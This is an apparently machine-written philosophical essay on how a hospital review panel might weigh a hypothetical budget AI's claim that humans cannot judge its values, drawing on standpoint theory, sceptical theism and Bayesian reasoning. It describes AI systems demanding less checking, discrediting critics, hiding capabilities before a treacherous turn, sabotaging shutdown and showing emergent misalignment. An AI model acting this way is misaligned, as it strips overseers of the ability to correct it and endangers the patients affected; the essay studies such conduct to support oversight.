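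Milanovich answers Bright's worry by denying that achieving a standpoint means accepting a fixed set of opinions. The work never ends, people can revise its results, and an analysis that doesn't fit the group's experience has failed. This would also be a good reply to an AI that told the reviewers they would approve of the closure once they understood its position. The AI would be treating agreement as the test of understanding, which is what Bright accuses academics of doing.

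### The AI as the one with less power

Standpoint theorists developed these ideas for human beings, but there is a case for extending them to the budget AI. A developer trains the AI, and the panel can reject whatever it proposes. To get its recommendations accepted, the AI has to anticipate how people see things, while people don't need to know how things look to the AI. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar asymmetry under colonial rule. Māori in New Zealand had to learn English, but the colonisers did not have to learn Māori, so only the Māori could understand the country from both perspectives.

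Cotton (2026), in *Digital Dirty Laundry*, compares chatbots to the servants who were "outsiders within". People tell chatbots things they hide from each other, such as embarrassing symptoms, because they assume a machine will not judge them. But Cotton argues that chatbots lack standpoints because they cannot reason reflectively, recognise their place in society or resist it.

That reasoning is less convincing now that an AI has solved research problems in physics and exposed errors in the specialists' solutions. Models that behave differently when they recognise a test are also responding to at least one feature of their situation. But Cotton also argues that the companies that control the conversations get most of the benefit, because they can search them for patterns, and this point does not depend on how well chatbots think. An AI's developer can often look up what the AI has seen, whereas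 Blanche's employers did not know what she had seen.

The AI's case then depends on whether the mechanisms work for it. It may well have better evidence on some questions. Suppose it notices that the panel rejects eight out of ten closures when patients attend the meeting, but only two out of ten when they don't. That would be a valuable discovery about a bias in the panel, which the reviewers could confirm from their own minutes, but it would not show that the AI weighs lives better.

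People whom a social order harms gain by finding out the truth about it, but training rewards a model for scoring high. Højmark and colleagues found that a model can come to follow what it believes the grader wants. This might lead the AI to study its overseers closely, but it would learn what persuades them, whether or not that is true. A future AI might have interests of its own, and so more of a servant's reasons to understand its masters, but it would then also have more reason to mislead them.

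Friction requires experience that conflicts with what others say. A woman who has heard that women are bad at mathematics may know from her own work that she is good at it. The AI could experience something similar if hospital data contradicted an official statement, such as that all regions have equal access to a treatment. But it would have to interpret the data with concepts and habits it acquired in training from people whose views it may need to correct. Petruzella (2026), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, describes a related problem with an AI's reports about its inner states, called the "credibility trap". If developers train a system either to claim or to deny that it is conscious, what it says about its consciousness is suspect. Petruzella thinks people should still evaluate such reports rather than dismiss them all in advance.

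New concepts are the mechanism most likely to help an AI. Copies of it in different hospitals will see different patients, and by comparing cases they might discover a kind of harm that nobody had named. Their common training would make their interpretations less varied than those of women with separate lives, but the discovery could still be real. The AI could then explain the new concept to the panel, as feminists taught others to recognise sexual harassment. The concept would support the AI's claim only if the AI could not explain it to people, and then the obstacle would be human understanding rather than position alone.

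Hartsock's original version of the theory gives the AI less support, because it concerns people's material lives, such as the paid and unpaid work they do, and an AI has no material life of that kind. In the 2025 blog post *the self undermining of feminist standpoint theory*, a critic complains that later theorists gave up this material basis and were left with little justification for their claims. The mechanisms that Toole and Tilton describe are a better justification than the critic allows, but they also make the advantage a matter of degree.

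### Whether humans are a special case

The panel can't refute the AI's claim just by pointing out that white women such as Lerner can understand racism. Other people could confirm that Lerner had understood the myth she criticised, but nobody has shown that a human can fully understand an AI's position. An AI may also differ from people more than any two people differ from each other.

But the strong thesis would apply to the AI as well. If nobody can escape the limits of their position, an AI that has never been ill, afraid of dying or dependent on a single clinic cannot judge what the closure means to the patients. Its recommendation would then be no more trustworthy than the panel's objection.

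The AI might reply that its limits are smaller because it has had to learn the human point of view, while people haven't had to learn the AI's. That may explain why people know less about AI systems than the systems know about people, but it doesn't explain why people could not learn more. The colonisers of New Zealand, for example, could have learned Māori even though they did not have to.

People have also criticised biases that benefit all humans. For centuries, some have argued that the suffering of animals matters, although most people had an interest in ignoring it. People may have missed other biases of this kind, and the AI may be able to point them out. But the criticism they have made shows that being human does not prevent people from noticing a bias in favour of humans.

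### The people the AI makes decisions about

The AI is in a stronger position than the rare-disease patients because it recommends what will happen to them. If the panel accepted that humans cannot judge the AI's values, nobody would be left to stop it. Standpoint theory would then give people reason to expect gaps in the AI's view, as in any ruler's. The panel also has power over the patients and can expect gaps in its own view.

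The patients can gain knowledge in all the ways that standpoint theorists describe. They may know that the next clinic is six hours away, or that local doctors do not recognise an emergency caused by their disease. They have strong reasons to find out what the closure would do. They can also compare their experiences and name problems that the hospital does not record.

An AI may fail to understand what marginalised people report. *Equity Bias* (2026) argues that AI systems can lack the concepts to interpret these people's experiences, and that the resulting errors can harm their health. *A database to support the evaluation of gender biases in GPT-4o output* (2025) draws on standpoint theory and likewise treats a language model as having a particular perspective on the world. A budgeting AI that learned mainly from hospital records could miss whatever the hospitals did not record.

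Even if the AI is best at the calculation, the patients could overturn its recommendation without disputing its values, by supplying a fact it lacks. Suppose the AI aims to save as many years of life as possible. It estimates that each million pounds saves 50 years in the rare-disease programme and 60 in cancer screening, so it recommends closing the programme. The patients then point out that other hospitals regularly telephone the programme's doctors for help with emergencies. The panel investigates and finds that these calls save another 15 years per million pounds. This raises the programme's total to 65 years, so the AI should change its recommendation by its own standard.

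The patients' position does not guarantee that they will notice everything or judge correctly. People can't investigate how an AI treats them if they don't know it is involved, as the 83-year-old Medicare patient didn't at his first two refusals. Patients may also be wrong about how well a treatment works, and they have an interest in keeping it.

Starting from the patients' lives raises a further problem. The people whose cancers the screening service would find do not yet know they are among them, so they cannot form a group or write to the panel. If the reviewers listened only to those who could speak for themselves, they might neglect people with just as much to lose. The methodological imperative does not require reviewers to listen so narrowly, since it concerns where some inquiries should begin, not whose interests should take priority. The panel could ask people whose cancers doctors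 found too late what earlier screening would have meant to them.

### What the panel should do with the AI's claim

Standpoint theory therefore gives the panel good reason to think it may be missing something, but no good reason to think it is unable to judge. Some people understand a situation better than others because they have different evidence, incentives and concepts, and all three can change. People can share evidence and teach concepts, and a health service can pay someone independent to look for what the reviewers would rather not know.

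When the AI says that the reviewers' position distorts their view, the reviewers should ask it which evidence they lack, which concept they need, or which interest is misleading them. A specific answer would give them something to investigate, and they might discover that the AI was right. Without one, being human is a reason for some general caution, but not for correcting their judgement in any particular direction.

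The reviewers may be tempted to accept the AI's claim. Tilton warns that the strong thesis gives powerful people an excuse for ignorance, because nobody can blame them for failing to learn what they could not have learned. A panel that believed it could not judge could approve the closure, blame the AI if it went badly, and never have to face the patients. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) lists a closely related wrong, in which powerful agents could learn marginalised people's perspectives but choose not to.

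The same list includes overburdening marginalised people with the work of explaining themselves. Seriously ill patients should not have to prove the same facts to every new committee. The panel can begin with complaints and testimony it already has, and pay patients for further help.

It should also be careful about having an AI summarise what they say. In *Pressing Matters*, Ramsoomair (2025) argues that language models make style and content more uniform, which reduces the friction people need in order to question prevailing views. A summary might describe patients as "concerned about access" and leave out the six-hour journey. The reviewers should therefore read at least some of the letters themselves, including ones the AI rates as unimportant.

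## Reasons said to lie beyond human understanding

Patients can supply facts that the AI lacks, but the AI may still answer that its reasons for the closure are too complex for any human to understand. The closest precedent for this incomprehensibility reading is a debate about God, which shows how much such a claim can establish. *Sceptical theists* argue that when suffering looks pointless to people, they cannot infer that God has no good reason to allow it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* points out, even an atheist can accept this, because it is a view about the limits of human knowledge.

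### Seeing no reason, and there being none

In 1979, the philosopher William Rowe described a fawn that dies after days of agony in a forest fire. His argument, slightly simplified, was this:

1. If God exists, God prevents all intense suffering unless doing so would mean losing some greater good.
2. Some intense suffering, such as the fawn's, serves no greater good.
3. So God does not exist.

Rowe supported the second step by inferring that the fawn's suffering probably serves no good, since people can't find one however hard they look. The panel reasons the same way when it looks for a benefit that would justify closing the rare-disease programme, finds none, and concludes that the AI has bad values. But the panel needs more evidence than Rowe, because one pointless evil would rule out a perfect God, while an AI with good values could still make a mistake.

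Stephen Wykstra replied in 1984 that people may say "it appears that *p*" only if they can reasonably believe that things would probably look different to them if *p* were false. *Skeptical Theism* (Perrine and Wykstra 2017) illustrates this condition with a doctor who picks a needle up off the floor, looks closely and sees no germs. She can't say that the needle appears to be free of germs, because it would look the same to her if it were covered in them. Wykstra thought that the fawn's case fails this test. He compared God's wisdom and ours to an adult's and a one-month-old baby's. The baby could hardly expect to see why its parents allow it to suffer some pain.

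Some critics think the condition rules out too many reasonable beliefs. For example, if a nursery tells a parent that a child has slept at nap time every day for three months, the parent can reasonably believe that the child is asleep at nap time today, even though the past reports would be the same if the child were awake. Wykstra and Perrine therefore restate the condition to require that the evidence be less than 50 percent likely if the belief is false. Philosophers still dispute whether this solves the problem. The important question for the panel is how likely the reviewers would be to miss a justification for the closure if there were one.

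Rowe later argued that because no good we know of would justify God in allowing certain horrific evils, probably no good at all would. Michael Bergmann replies that we have no good reason to think the goods we know of are representative of all the goods there are, though he does not claim that they are unrepresentative. Similarly, a gardener who has grown many kinds of hot pepper can generalize about when hot peppers flower, but one who has grown only habaneros can't. Bergmann says the same about the evils we know of, and about the ways we know of that goods depend on allowing evils.

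That last point applies well to a budget, but it gives little support to the AI's claim. A novice at chess knows that a grandmaster wants to win without seeing how a particular move helps. Similarly, the reviewers might know that the AI aims to save lives without seeing how the closure does so. They would understand its aim but not its methods, and they could still check the results, as the novice can see who wins. People would be unable to judge the AI's values only if it were pursuing goods that they cannot understand at all.

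### Whether a harmful recommendation would look different

Two AIs might both recommend the closure, one because it has found a real benefit that no reviewer could follow, and the other because it gives too little weight to people with rare diseases. Both tell the panel that its members could not understand their reasons. In both cases, the reviewers see the same savings and the same patients losing their treatment. By Wykstra's condition, they cannot say that the closure appears either harmful or beneficial, because it would look the same either way.

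The two cases may look different later. If the AI has promised that the savings will prevent deaths from cancer, the panel can count cancer deaths. But if the count is disappointing, the AI might reply that the real benefit is one no human would think to count. The panel could not then tell, from anything it observed, which of the two AIs it had.

However, it is hard to see what that benefit could be. A health service exists to help people live longer and suffer less, and people usually notice whether it does. Some benefits are slow or hidden, such as preventing an epidemic, but an AI can explain those. A benefit to patients that no patient could recognise, even after an explanation, is a much stranger idea than a benefit known only to God, because God's purposes may extend far beyond human lives.

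### The symmetry argument

If the AI's claim were true without qualification, it would undermine praise of the AI as much as criticism:

1. Suppose that people cannot judge the AI's values at all.
2. Then they cannot say how an AI with good values would be likely to behave, because it might have reasons beyond their understanding for doing almost anything.
3. So conduct that looks bad to them is no evidence that its values are bad.
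4. For the same reason, conduct that looks good to them is no evidence that its values are good.
5. So if they have any reason to trust its values, that reason must come from something other than its conduct.

To accept the third step, as the AI wants, the panel must also accept the fourth. Law (2010), in *The evil-god challenge*, asks why it is more reasonable to believe in an all-good god than in an all-evil one. A similar question arises about the AI, because once the panel accepts that good values can lie behind a closure that looks cruel, it cannot rule out bad values behind a thousand recommendations that look kind.

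Climenhaga, in *If We Can’t Tell What Theism Predicts*, works out the argument for God in probabilities, and his sums also work for the AI. Let *G* mean that the AI's values are good, and *C* that it has behaved as it has, including any closures that look wrong. Then

*P*(*G* | *C*) / *P*(not *G* | *C*) = [*P*(*G*) / *P*(not *G*)] × [*P*(*C* | *G*) / *P*(*C* | not *G*)]

Suppose the panel starts out 90 percent sure that the AI's values are good. It thinks an AI with bad values would have a 10 percent chance of behaving like this, and an AI with good values would have a 1 in 1,000 chance. The odds that the AI's values are good then fall from 9:1 to 9:100, which is a probability of about 8 percent.

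The AI objects that the panel has no idea how an AI with good values would behave. If so, the chance that such an AI would behave as this one did could be anything from 0 to 1, and the probability that this AI's values are good could be anything from 0 to about 99 percent. The objection undermines the low figure but doesn't support a high one. Further evidence can't raise the bottom of the range, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

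The AI cannot save its claim that humans are unable to judge its values by saying that the panel needs only a comparison. Climenhaga agrees that people can often compare two quantities without knowing either, as when they see that one tree is about twice as tall as another. But if the reviewers can tell that the AI's conduct fits good values better than bad ones, they can judge its values to some extent, and the claim is false.

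Another possible reply is that the panel cannot judge single decisions but can see that the record as a whole is good. In *The Limits of Skeptical Theism*, Simek (2025) rejects the corresponding argument about God. If nobody can say how likely any single evil would be given God's existence, then nobody can say how likely all the evils together would be. The AI could avoid this result by conceding that people can judge all but a few of its decisions. It would then have to accept the panel's verdict on the decisions people can judge, including any that the panel thinks are wrong.

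The claim can therefore block an objection to the AI's values, but it cannot earn the AI any trust.

### Good behaviour in tests

Danaher pointed out in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015) that people who fear advanced AI sometimes use the same kind of argument in the opposite direction. An obvious way to make an AI safe is to test it repeatedly in a closed environment and release it only if it behaves well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that an AI with hostile aims might behave well until it was too strong to stop, which he called the *treacherous turn*. It might even fail tests on purpose to hide how capable it was. If Bostrom is right, people should expect good behaviour in tests from both a safe AI and a dangerous one.

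Sceptical theists argue that we can't conclude something is evil because it seems evil. Bostrom similarly argues that we can't conclude an AI is safe because it seems safe. Both arguments appeal to the limits of human minds and the powers of a greater one, so Danaher argues that they may have similar drawbacks. Critics say that sceptical theism would lead to moral paralysis. Someone who finds a badly injured child tied to a tree should obviously help, but the critics say that a sceptical theist can't be confident of this, since for all they know the child's suffering serves some greater good.

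In the case of AI, Danaher describes the result as a "paralysing suspicion" of every system. Even Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing Watson might have been biding its time. One could conclude that the idea of a treacherous turn is absurd, because people successfully rely on machines that have worked well before. Or one could conclude that the danger is even worse than Bostrom thinks and that people should stop developing AI altogether. Danaher does not choose between these conclusions. He thinks people first have to settle how likely a frightening possibility must be before they should act on it.

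The first conclusion is less convincing than it was in 2015, because some models now behave differently when they recognise a test. But researchers discovered this by testing them, which counts against the idea that tests reveal nothing. Evidence can make hidden bad values seem more or less likely, so it makes little sense to treat the possibility of them as a reason to ignore all evidence.

A panel that accepted both the AI's argument and Bostrom's without qualification could learn nothing from the AI's conduct, but it would still have to set a budget. In reply to the paralysis objection, Perrine and Wykstra suggest, following the philosopher Derek Parfit, that what people ought to do may depend only on consequences that humans can assess. On this view, the person in the wood should free the child, and the panel can act rightly on the reasons it can see, even if there are others. The panel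 could use this view to make its decision, but not to find out whether the AI is wrong.

### Partial access and prior evidence

Sceptical theists usually accept that people can judge some things. Perrine and Wykstra compare God's plans to the budget of a state university with more than a hundred thousand employees. Most outsiders cannot judge most of its financial decisions, but they could still recognise that abolishing the chemistry department and filling its laboratories with video games would be irresponsible.

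Similarly, the reviewers may not understand why the AI has moved 2 percent of one hospital's funds to another, but they would know something was wrong if it closed every emergency department to redecorate its offices. If the AI accepts this, it admits that people know something about what good values rule out. If it doesn't, it could use its claim to excuse anything it did. Critics raise the same problem for sceptical theism, which they think would excuse God even if every creature suffered intensely and without end. Bergmann answers that a believer can add a principle, such as that a good God would not give every creature a life that was bad overall. But the believer then needs a reason for that principle that their own scepticism doesn't undermine.

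Even a little access makes a large difference to the results. Suppose the reviewers can say only that an AI with good values would have at least a 5 percent chance of behaving as this one has, and they still think an AI with bad values would have a 10 percent chance. The table gives the resulting range for the probability that the AI's values are good.

| What the panel knows about how an AI with good values would behave | Panel starts 90% sure | Panel starts 50% sure |
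|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0–99% | 0–91% |
| It has at least a 5% chance of behaving like this | 82–99% | 33–91% |

The panel's starting point matters much more in the second row than in the first, where the bottom of the range is zero in both cases. The panel can base its starting point on evidence about how the developer made the system, such as what the training rewarded and what audits of earlier versions found. It can use this evidence without understanding the closure. The debate about God has no real equivalent to this evidence, because nobody can inspect how God came to have certain values.

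On the other hand, the God of the debate is good by definition, while the panel is trying to find out whether the AI is good. The AI's intelligence may not show that it is. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Danaher has some sympathy for the opposite view that, if there are moral truths, a more intelligent being is more likely to discover them and act on them, but the panel can hardly assume this.

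The reviewers might also ask how far they can rely on the AI's word. Wielenberg (2025), in *Opaque Theism and Divine Testimony*, considers a speaker whose reasons are mostly beyond us and who has deceived people before. Customers normally trust a waiter not to poison their coffee. They would lose that trust, and stop believing what the waiter said, if the waiter had poisoned and deceived other customers for reasons they could not understand. They might be able to tell when another lie was likely if they knew the waiter's reasons, and they might still rely on the waiter's record if the waiter had never deceived anyone.

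An AI that says its reasons are beyond human understanding needs a clean record of honesty more than other systems do. If the panel finds that it has knowingly given false patient numbers, the panel can no longer presume it is sincere about reasons nobody can check. A clean record is weaker evidence of sincerity than a known lie is of insincerity, since an AI planning a treacherous turn would also try to keep its record clean.

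### What ants could tell about humans

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer describes what may be the strongest case for the incomprehensibility reading. He imagines that ants have got humans to do what the ants want, as the ants understand it, and uses seven short memoirs by these humans to show how this might go. In the first, the humans build bridges for their colonies and kill anteaters but never study disease, so they cannot help when ants begin to die in large numbers.

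In the second memoir, the humans have more freedom and get great satisfaction from killing anteaters. They breed anteaters on vast farms and release them next to the ant colonies in order to kill them. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants before the humans kill it. The ants don't understand what is happening, and could not even if the humans tried to explain.

The ants could prevent this by allowing only actions they recognise. In the fifth memoir, which has this rule, the humans can lead infected ants away from the colony but cannot develop a treatment for the fungus that is killing them, and many colonies collapse. If the ants allow actions they don't understand, they may get the treatment or the farms. They cannot tell which beforehand because, in Wykstra's terms, a harmful plan and a beneficial one would look the same to them.

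The humans might instead try to work out what the ants would want if they understood more. In the last memoir, a council of humans does this and decides to send some ants into space at close to the speed of light, so that those ants can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand such a choice would no longer be much like ants.

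This is a serious problem if an AI is ever as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. But people, unlike ants, can ask questions and learn new concepts. A reviewer can ask what the closure is for, say which part of the answer is unclear, and ask again. People once lacked the concept of infectious disease, which the ants in the story can never understand, and now teach it to children. Wykstra's baby may also understand its parents' reasons when it grows up.

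Conitzer considers whether people could keep up with a superintelligence through language, culture and help from AI. He finds this more plausible than the idea that AI will never get far ahead of people, but sees no reason to be confident that nothing important would remain beyond them. He cites quantum physics, which people still struggle to understand intuitively after a century. However, physicists can test the theory's predictions, so people can judge some things quite well without understanding them intuitively.

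Asking questions helps only if the AI answers honestly, and people may feel they have understood an explanation when they haven't. A second AI might explain the first one's reasons, but people would then have to trust the second. *Artificial intelligence and the alienness of God* (2025) argues that any AI able to make the problem of evil tractable would probably be as opaque to us as the world God created. People have learned many new concepts, but this does not prove they can learn every concept a superintelligence might use.

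The incomprehensibility reading may therefore be true one day of some AI's reasons for some decisions, but the budget AI has not shown that it is true of the closure. The closure affects people through illness, treatment and death, which the reviewers understand. They can ask the AI to teach them any concept they are missing, and take as long over it as the decision allows. If they still cannot follow its reasons and reject the closure, their caution may deprive patients of something as valuable as the ants' treatment for the fungus, but that possibility is not evidence that the AI's values are good.

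## What the claim is evidence of, and its warning signs

The budget AI's claim that the reviewers cannot judge its values is part of its behaviour, and they can weigh it like the rest, whether or not it is true. They can ask how likely an AI with good values would be to make this claim, and how likely an AI with bad values would be. An AI that says its values are wholly beyond human judgement would deny that the reviewers can estimate this. But if they can't, then by the symmetry argument its good conduct gives them no reason to trust it either.

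Whether the claim is true is a separate question from whether the AI's values are good. An AI might be right that no reviewer understands how it weighs lives and still have bad values. It might also underestimate the reviewers even though its values are good.

### A worked example

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if another is. The panel multiplies its starting odds that the AI's values are bad by this ratio, following the same rule that Climenhaga used for God.

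The numbers in this example are invented. Before the AI says anything about its reviewers, the panel thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its values are bad. The panel also thinks an AI with good values would have a 10 percent chance of making the bare claim, and an AI with bad values would have a 15 percent chance. Out of 1,000 such systems, 900 have good values, and 90 of these make the claim. The other 100 have bad values, and 15 of these make it. So 15 of the 105 systems that make the claim, or about 14 percent, have bad values, and the panel should be only slightly more worried than before.

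Now suppose the AI adds that the panel should therefore stop reviewing its recommendations. If 2 percent of good systems and 20 percent of bad ones would do this, that makes 18 good systems and 20 bad ones, and the probability of bad values rises to about 53 percent. The table shows how the result changes with the panel's starting point and estimates.

| What the AI does | Likelihood ratio | Panel starts 1% suspicious | Panel starts 10% suspicious | Panel starts 30% suspicious |
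|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the bare claim (good 0.10, bad 0.15) | 1.5 | 1.5% | 14% | 39% |
| Also demands less checking (good 0.02, bad 0.20) | 10 | 9% | 53% | 81% |
| Also demands less checking, if good systems do so more often (good 0.10, bad 0.20) | 2 | 2% | 18% | 46% |

The panel's estimate of how a good system would behave matters a lot. If good systems demanded less checking in 10 percent of cases instead of 2 percent, such a demand would raise the panel's suspicion only from 10 percent to 18 percent.

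An AI that never makes the claim is only slightly more trustworthy than average. With the original numbers, 857 of the 1,000 systems never make it, and 65 of those, or about 8 percent, have bad values, compared with 10 percent of all the systems. A system with bad values may also keep quiet because it expects the claim to arouse suspicion. If this made bad systems half as likely as good ones to make the bare claim, the claim would be evidence of good values, and the probability of bad values would fall from 10 percent to about 5.

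The panel has no measurements to replace these guesses, but a developer could collect some. It could plant known objectives in several versions of a model, as Højmark and colleagues did, then have people object to each version's recommendations and count how often it claimed that humans cannot judge its values. The counts might not apply to objectives that arise by accident in training, but they would be better than invented numbers.

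### Other reasons for making the claim

Someone may have led the AI to make the claim. Suppose a reviewer asks whether people could ever really judge a mind like the AI's, and the question leads another 30 percent of good systems and another 30 percent of bad ones to make the claim. The probabilities become 0.40 and 0.45, the ratio falls from 1.5 to about 1.1, and the panel should raise its estimate only from 10 to 11 percent.

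*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on misaligned AI, argues that what models say often depends on cues in the prompt rather than on stable convictions. It discusses experiments in which models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, even when the prompt told them to allow it. Later investigators traced much of this apparent self-preservation to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task. The budget AI might likewise dispute the panel's competence because an objection is keeping it from finishing the budget. The reviewers can investigate this by putting the same objection, in neutral words, to fresh copies of the AI.

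The AI may also be imitating what it has read. Its training text probably includes novels about machines that outgrow their makers and work by philosophers who think human moral judgement is poor. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warned that online predictions of misaligned AI could be self-fulfilling, because a model might learn that powerful AI systems behave badly and then act accordingly. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this idea by training language models from scratch on varying amounts of text about AI. Extra text about misaligned AI noticeably increased misaligned behaviour, while extra text about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment score from 45 to 9 percent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

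Even when an AI makes this claim by imitating fiction, the imitation isn't always harmless. The claim is hardly evidence about the AI's values if it has only picked up a line from a novel, but an AI that has picked up the character who speaks the line may also act like that character.

Training for one purpose can also have side effects on what a model says about itself. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes work by Chua and colleagues, who trained models on text in which an AI claims to be conscious. The models then also said that they disliked having their reasoning monitored, felt sad about shutdown and wanted autonomy, though the training text mentioned none of these. The effect was largest in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and smaller in two openly available models. Chua and colleagues still described the models' behaviour as cooperative. A model trained to talk about its inner life might start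 saying that outsiders cannot judge it, while still dividing a budget the same way as before.

### Hostility after narrow training

Betley and colleagues reported a more worrying side effect in 2025. After they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws, it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humanity. The retrained model gave harmful answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did, according to Nature Asia's (2026) summary of the *Nature* paper. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment* and found it in other models too, including one from Alibaba.

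Later researchers produced the effect with other kinds of training data. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models, each trained narrowly on one subject (medicine, finance or sport), gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent of the time, respectively. But such rates depend heavily on the method of measurement. When Gupta and colleagues re-scored one set of answers, the rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent, depending on which AI model judged the answers and how borderline scores were treated. They also trained a small model on harmless but odd material, such as unpopular tastes in art, and it still gave misaligned answers about 5 percent of the time.

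Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used better controls. They trained eight models on 13 harmful datasets and, for 12 of these, trained matching models on the same prompts with good answers. The matching models showed almost no emergent misalignment, so the harmful answers probably caused most of the effect. The researchers also measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, such as deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. Models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour could behave badly in very different ways.

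Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some think narrow training strengthens a villainous character the model had already learned from its training text. Others point to the intentions that the training examples imply, or to the training process itself. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the damage is broad but uneven, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicts which questions it will answer badly afterwards.

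If the budget AI began to speak of people with contempt after an update, the panel should therefore ask the developer what had changed in its training, because the same change might have affected its recommendations. But the panel could not tell from hostile words which recommendations to distrust, because models with similar overall rates differ so much. Polite words would not be much reassurance either. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues, at Anthropic, found emergent misalignment under realistic training conditions. Standard safety training made their model behave well in conversation, but the model still behaved badly when carrying out tasks.

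### Avoiding checks and tests

These experiments counted harmful answers, not claims about human judgement, so the panel still has to reason about which forms of the claim a bad system would make more often than a good one. One is a demand for less checking, because a bad system has more to lose from checks. A review may stop what a bad system favours, while it delays a good system's recommendations and occasionally blocks a sound one. A good system may also have its own reasons to accept correction. The demand also doesn't follow from the claim, because people who cannot judge an AI's values have no assurance that they are good, and so have reason to want more protection.

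A truthful expert may still want less checking. Surgeons could not operate if a committee voted on every cut, and patients may die waiting if the panel takes six months over each recommendation. But an expert with this complaint can usually suggest a different check, such as reviewing every closure and a random tenth of the small transfers. The panel should worry more if the AI's proposal would also take away the panel's power to reverse a decision later.

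It is also a bad sign if the AI rejects every test the panel could use. *Here be Dragons* (Boudry, 2011) examines similar behaviour among defenders of pseudoscience. Some advocates of alternative medicine say every patient is unique, so no trial comparing groups of patients can count against their treatments. Some parapsychologists blame failed experiments on the presence of sceptics, whose minds supposedly disrupt psychic powers. A system with bad values has more reason to refuse fair tests than one with good values, which would expect to pass at least some of them and would gain by agreeing to them.

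Refusing a bad test is not suspicious. The AI would be right to reject a test that scored it by how often it agreed with the reviewers, just as a mathematician would be right not to let a public vote decide whether a proof was valid. If the AI's reasons were beyond human understanding, it might have no test to offer for them, but it could still accept tests of other things, such as whether it reports patient numbers honestly. So the panel should ask the AI to propose a test and to say in advance what result would count against it.

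The AI can do this only if it makes its claim more specific. *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation* (Napolitano, 2021) compares two theories about the attacks of 11 September 2001. The theory that somebody arranged them and is hiding the truth is compatible with any evidence, but only because it predicts nothing specific. The theory that officials demolished the towers with explosives predicts a certain amount of residue, and loses support if investigators find too little. Similarly, nothing the reviewers do could conflict with the bare claim that humans cannot judge the AI's values. But if the AI predicts that the reviewers will reject a closure after meeting the patients and accept the same closure on paper, they can test that prediction.

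### Turning objections and critics into support

A *self-sealing claim* is framed so that every objection counts as support for it. Boudry and Braeckman's main example is Freud, who thought people repress painful wishes and resist anyone who tries to reveal them. Freud attributed his critics' arguments to the same resistance, so each new argument against his theory seemed to confirm it.

If the reviewers object to closing the rare-disease programme, the AI may similarly reply that people who cannot understand its values would be expected to object. But people would also be expected to object to a bad closure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the reviewers would object to 70 percent of good closures whose reasons they could not follow, and to 90 percent of bad ones. An objection would then be weak evidence that the closure was bad, since it would be about 1.3 times as likely if the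 closure were bad as if it were good. It could support the AI only if the reviewers objected more often to good closures than to bad ones. Napolitano finds it hard to imagine apparent counter-evidence supporting a theory in this way, and thinks it is neutral at best.

The AI's reply may be more persuasive if it predicted the objection. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen imagines a cult leader who teaches that ghosts from Mars control everyone outside the group and will make them deny it. When outsiders deny it, the leader's prediction comes true and the followers trust the leader more. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this *evidential preemption*. If the AI correctly warns the reviewers that they will find the closure repugnant, that doesn't show they are wrong to object, because anyone could have predicted their reaction whether the closure was right or wrong.

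Some objections do come from human limits. The reviewers may resist the closure because they have met the patients who would lose their treatment, but not the people cancer screening would save. If people cannot judge the AI's values, their criticism of those values is worth little, so the claim also protects itself from criticism. This would be so even if the claim were true, just as someone who has uncovered a real conspiracy has to expect a cover-up. The panel should be concerned if the AI uses the claim instead of answering the objection. Even if Freud was right about some of his critics' repressed wishes, he still had to answer their arguments.

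The AI may also try to discredit other people the panel could consult. Nguyen distinguishes an epistemic bubble, whose members have not heard other views, from an *echo chamber*, whose members have learned to distrust everyone outside it. Hearing the other side can burst a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber. For example, users of an online forum believed that a pizza restaurant was the site of a child-trafficking ring. One of them, Edgar Welch, forced his way in with a rifle, found no captive children and surrendered to the police. The other users concluded that he was a paid actor.

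Suppose the budget AI tells the panel that outside statisticians do not understand its methods, that the auditors resent it, and that a rival AI is protecting the business of the rival's own developer. Each statement might be true, but if the panel accepts them all, it has nobody left to consult except the budget AI. A system with bad values has more to gain from this than one with good values, because independent critics are most likely to expose it.

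Distrusting most people is sometimes reasonable. Nguyen gives the example of someone who opposed the Nazis during their rise in Germany and would have done well to believe that most people were corrupt and untrustworthy. Such distrust depends on what the people are like, whereas an echo chamber discredits outsiders just for being outsiders. The panel can ask the AI for evidence against each critic and ask which independent critics it would trust. The panel should also check whether the AI thought well of the statisticians until they disagreed with it.

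### Claims that grow and arguments that change

Suppose the AI shows that the reviewers cannot follow its model of how an epidemic would spread. A month later, when they object to closing the rare-disease programme, it cites this as proof that they cannot judge its values. Boudry and Braeckman discuss the philosopher Nicholas Shackel's comparison of such arguments to a medieval castle, whose defenders retreated to a strong tower when an enemy came and later returned to the desirable but poorly defended land. The AI can easily defend the statement that some of its calculations are too complex for the reviewers, but it is using that statement to win acceptance of the much broader claim that they cannot judge its values.

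The claim that humans cannot judge an AI's values is stronger evidence of bad values when the AI extends it to simpler decisions. A system with good values can defend those decisions on their merits, but one with bad values needs the broader claim to protect decisions that people could otherwise see were wrong.

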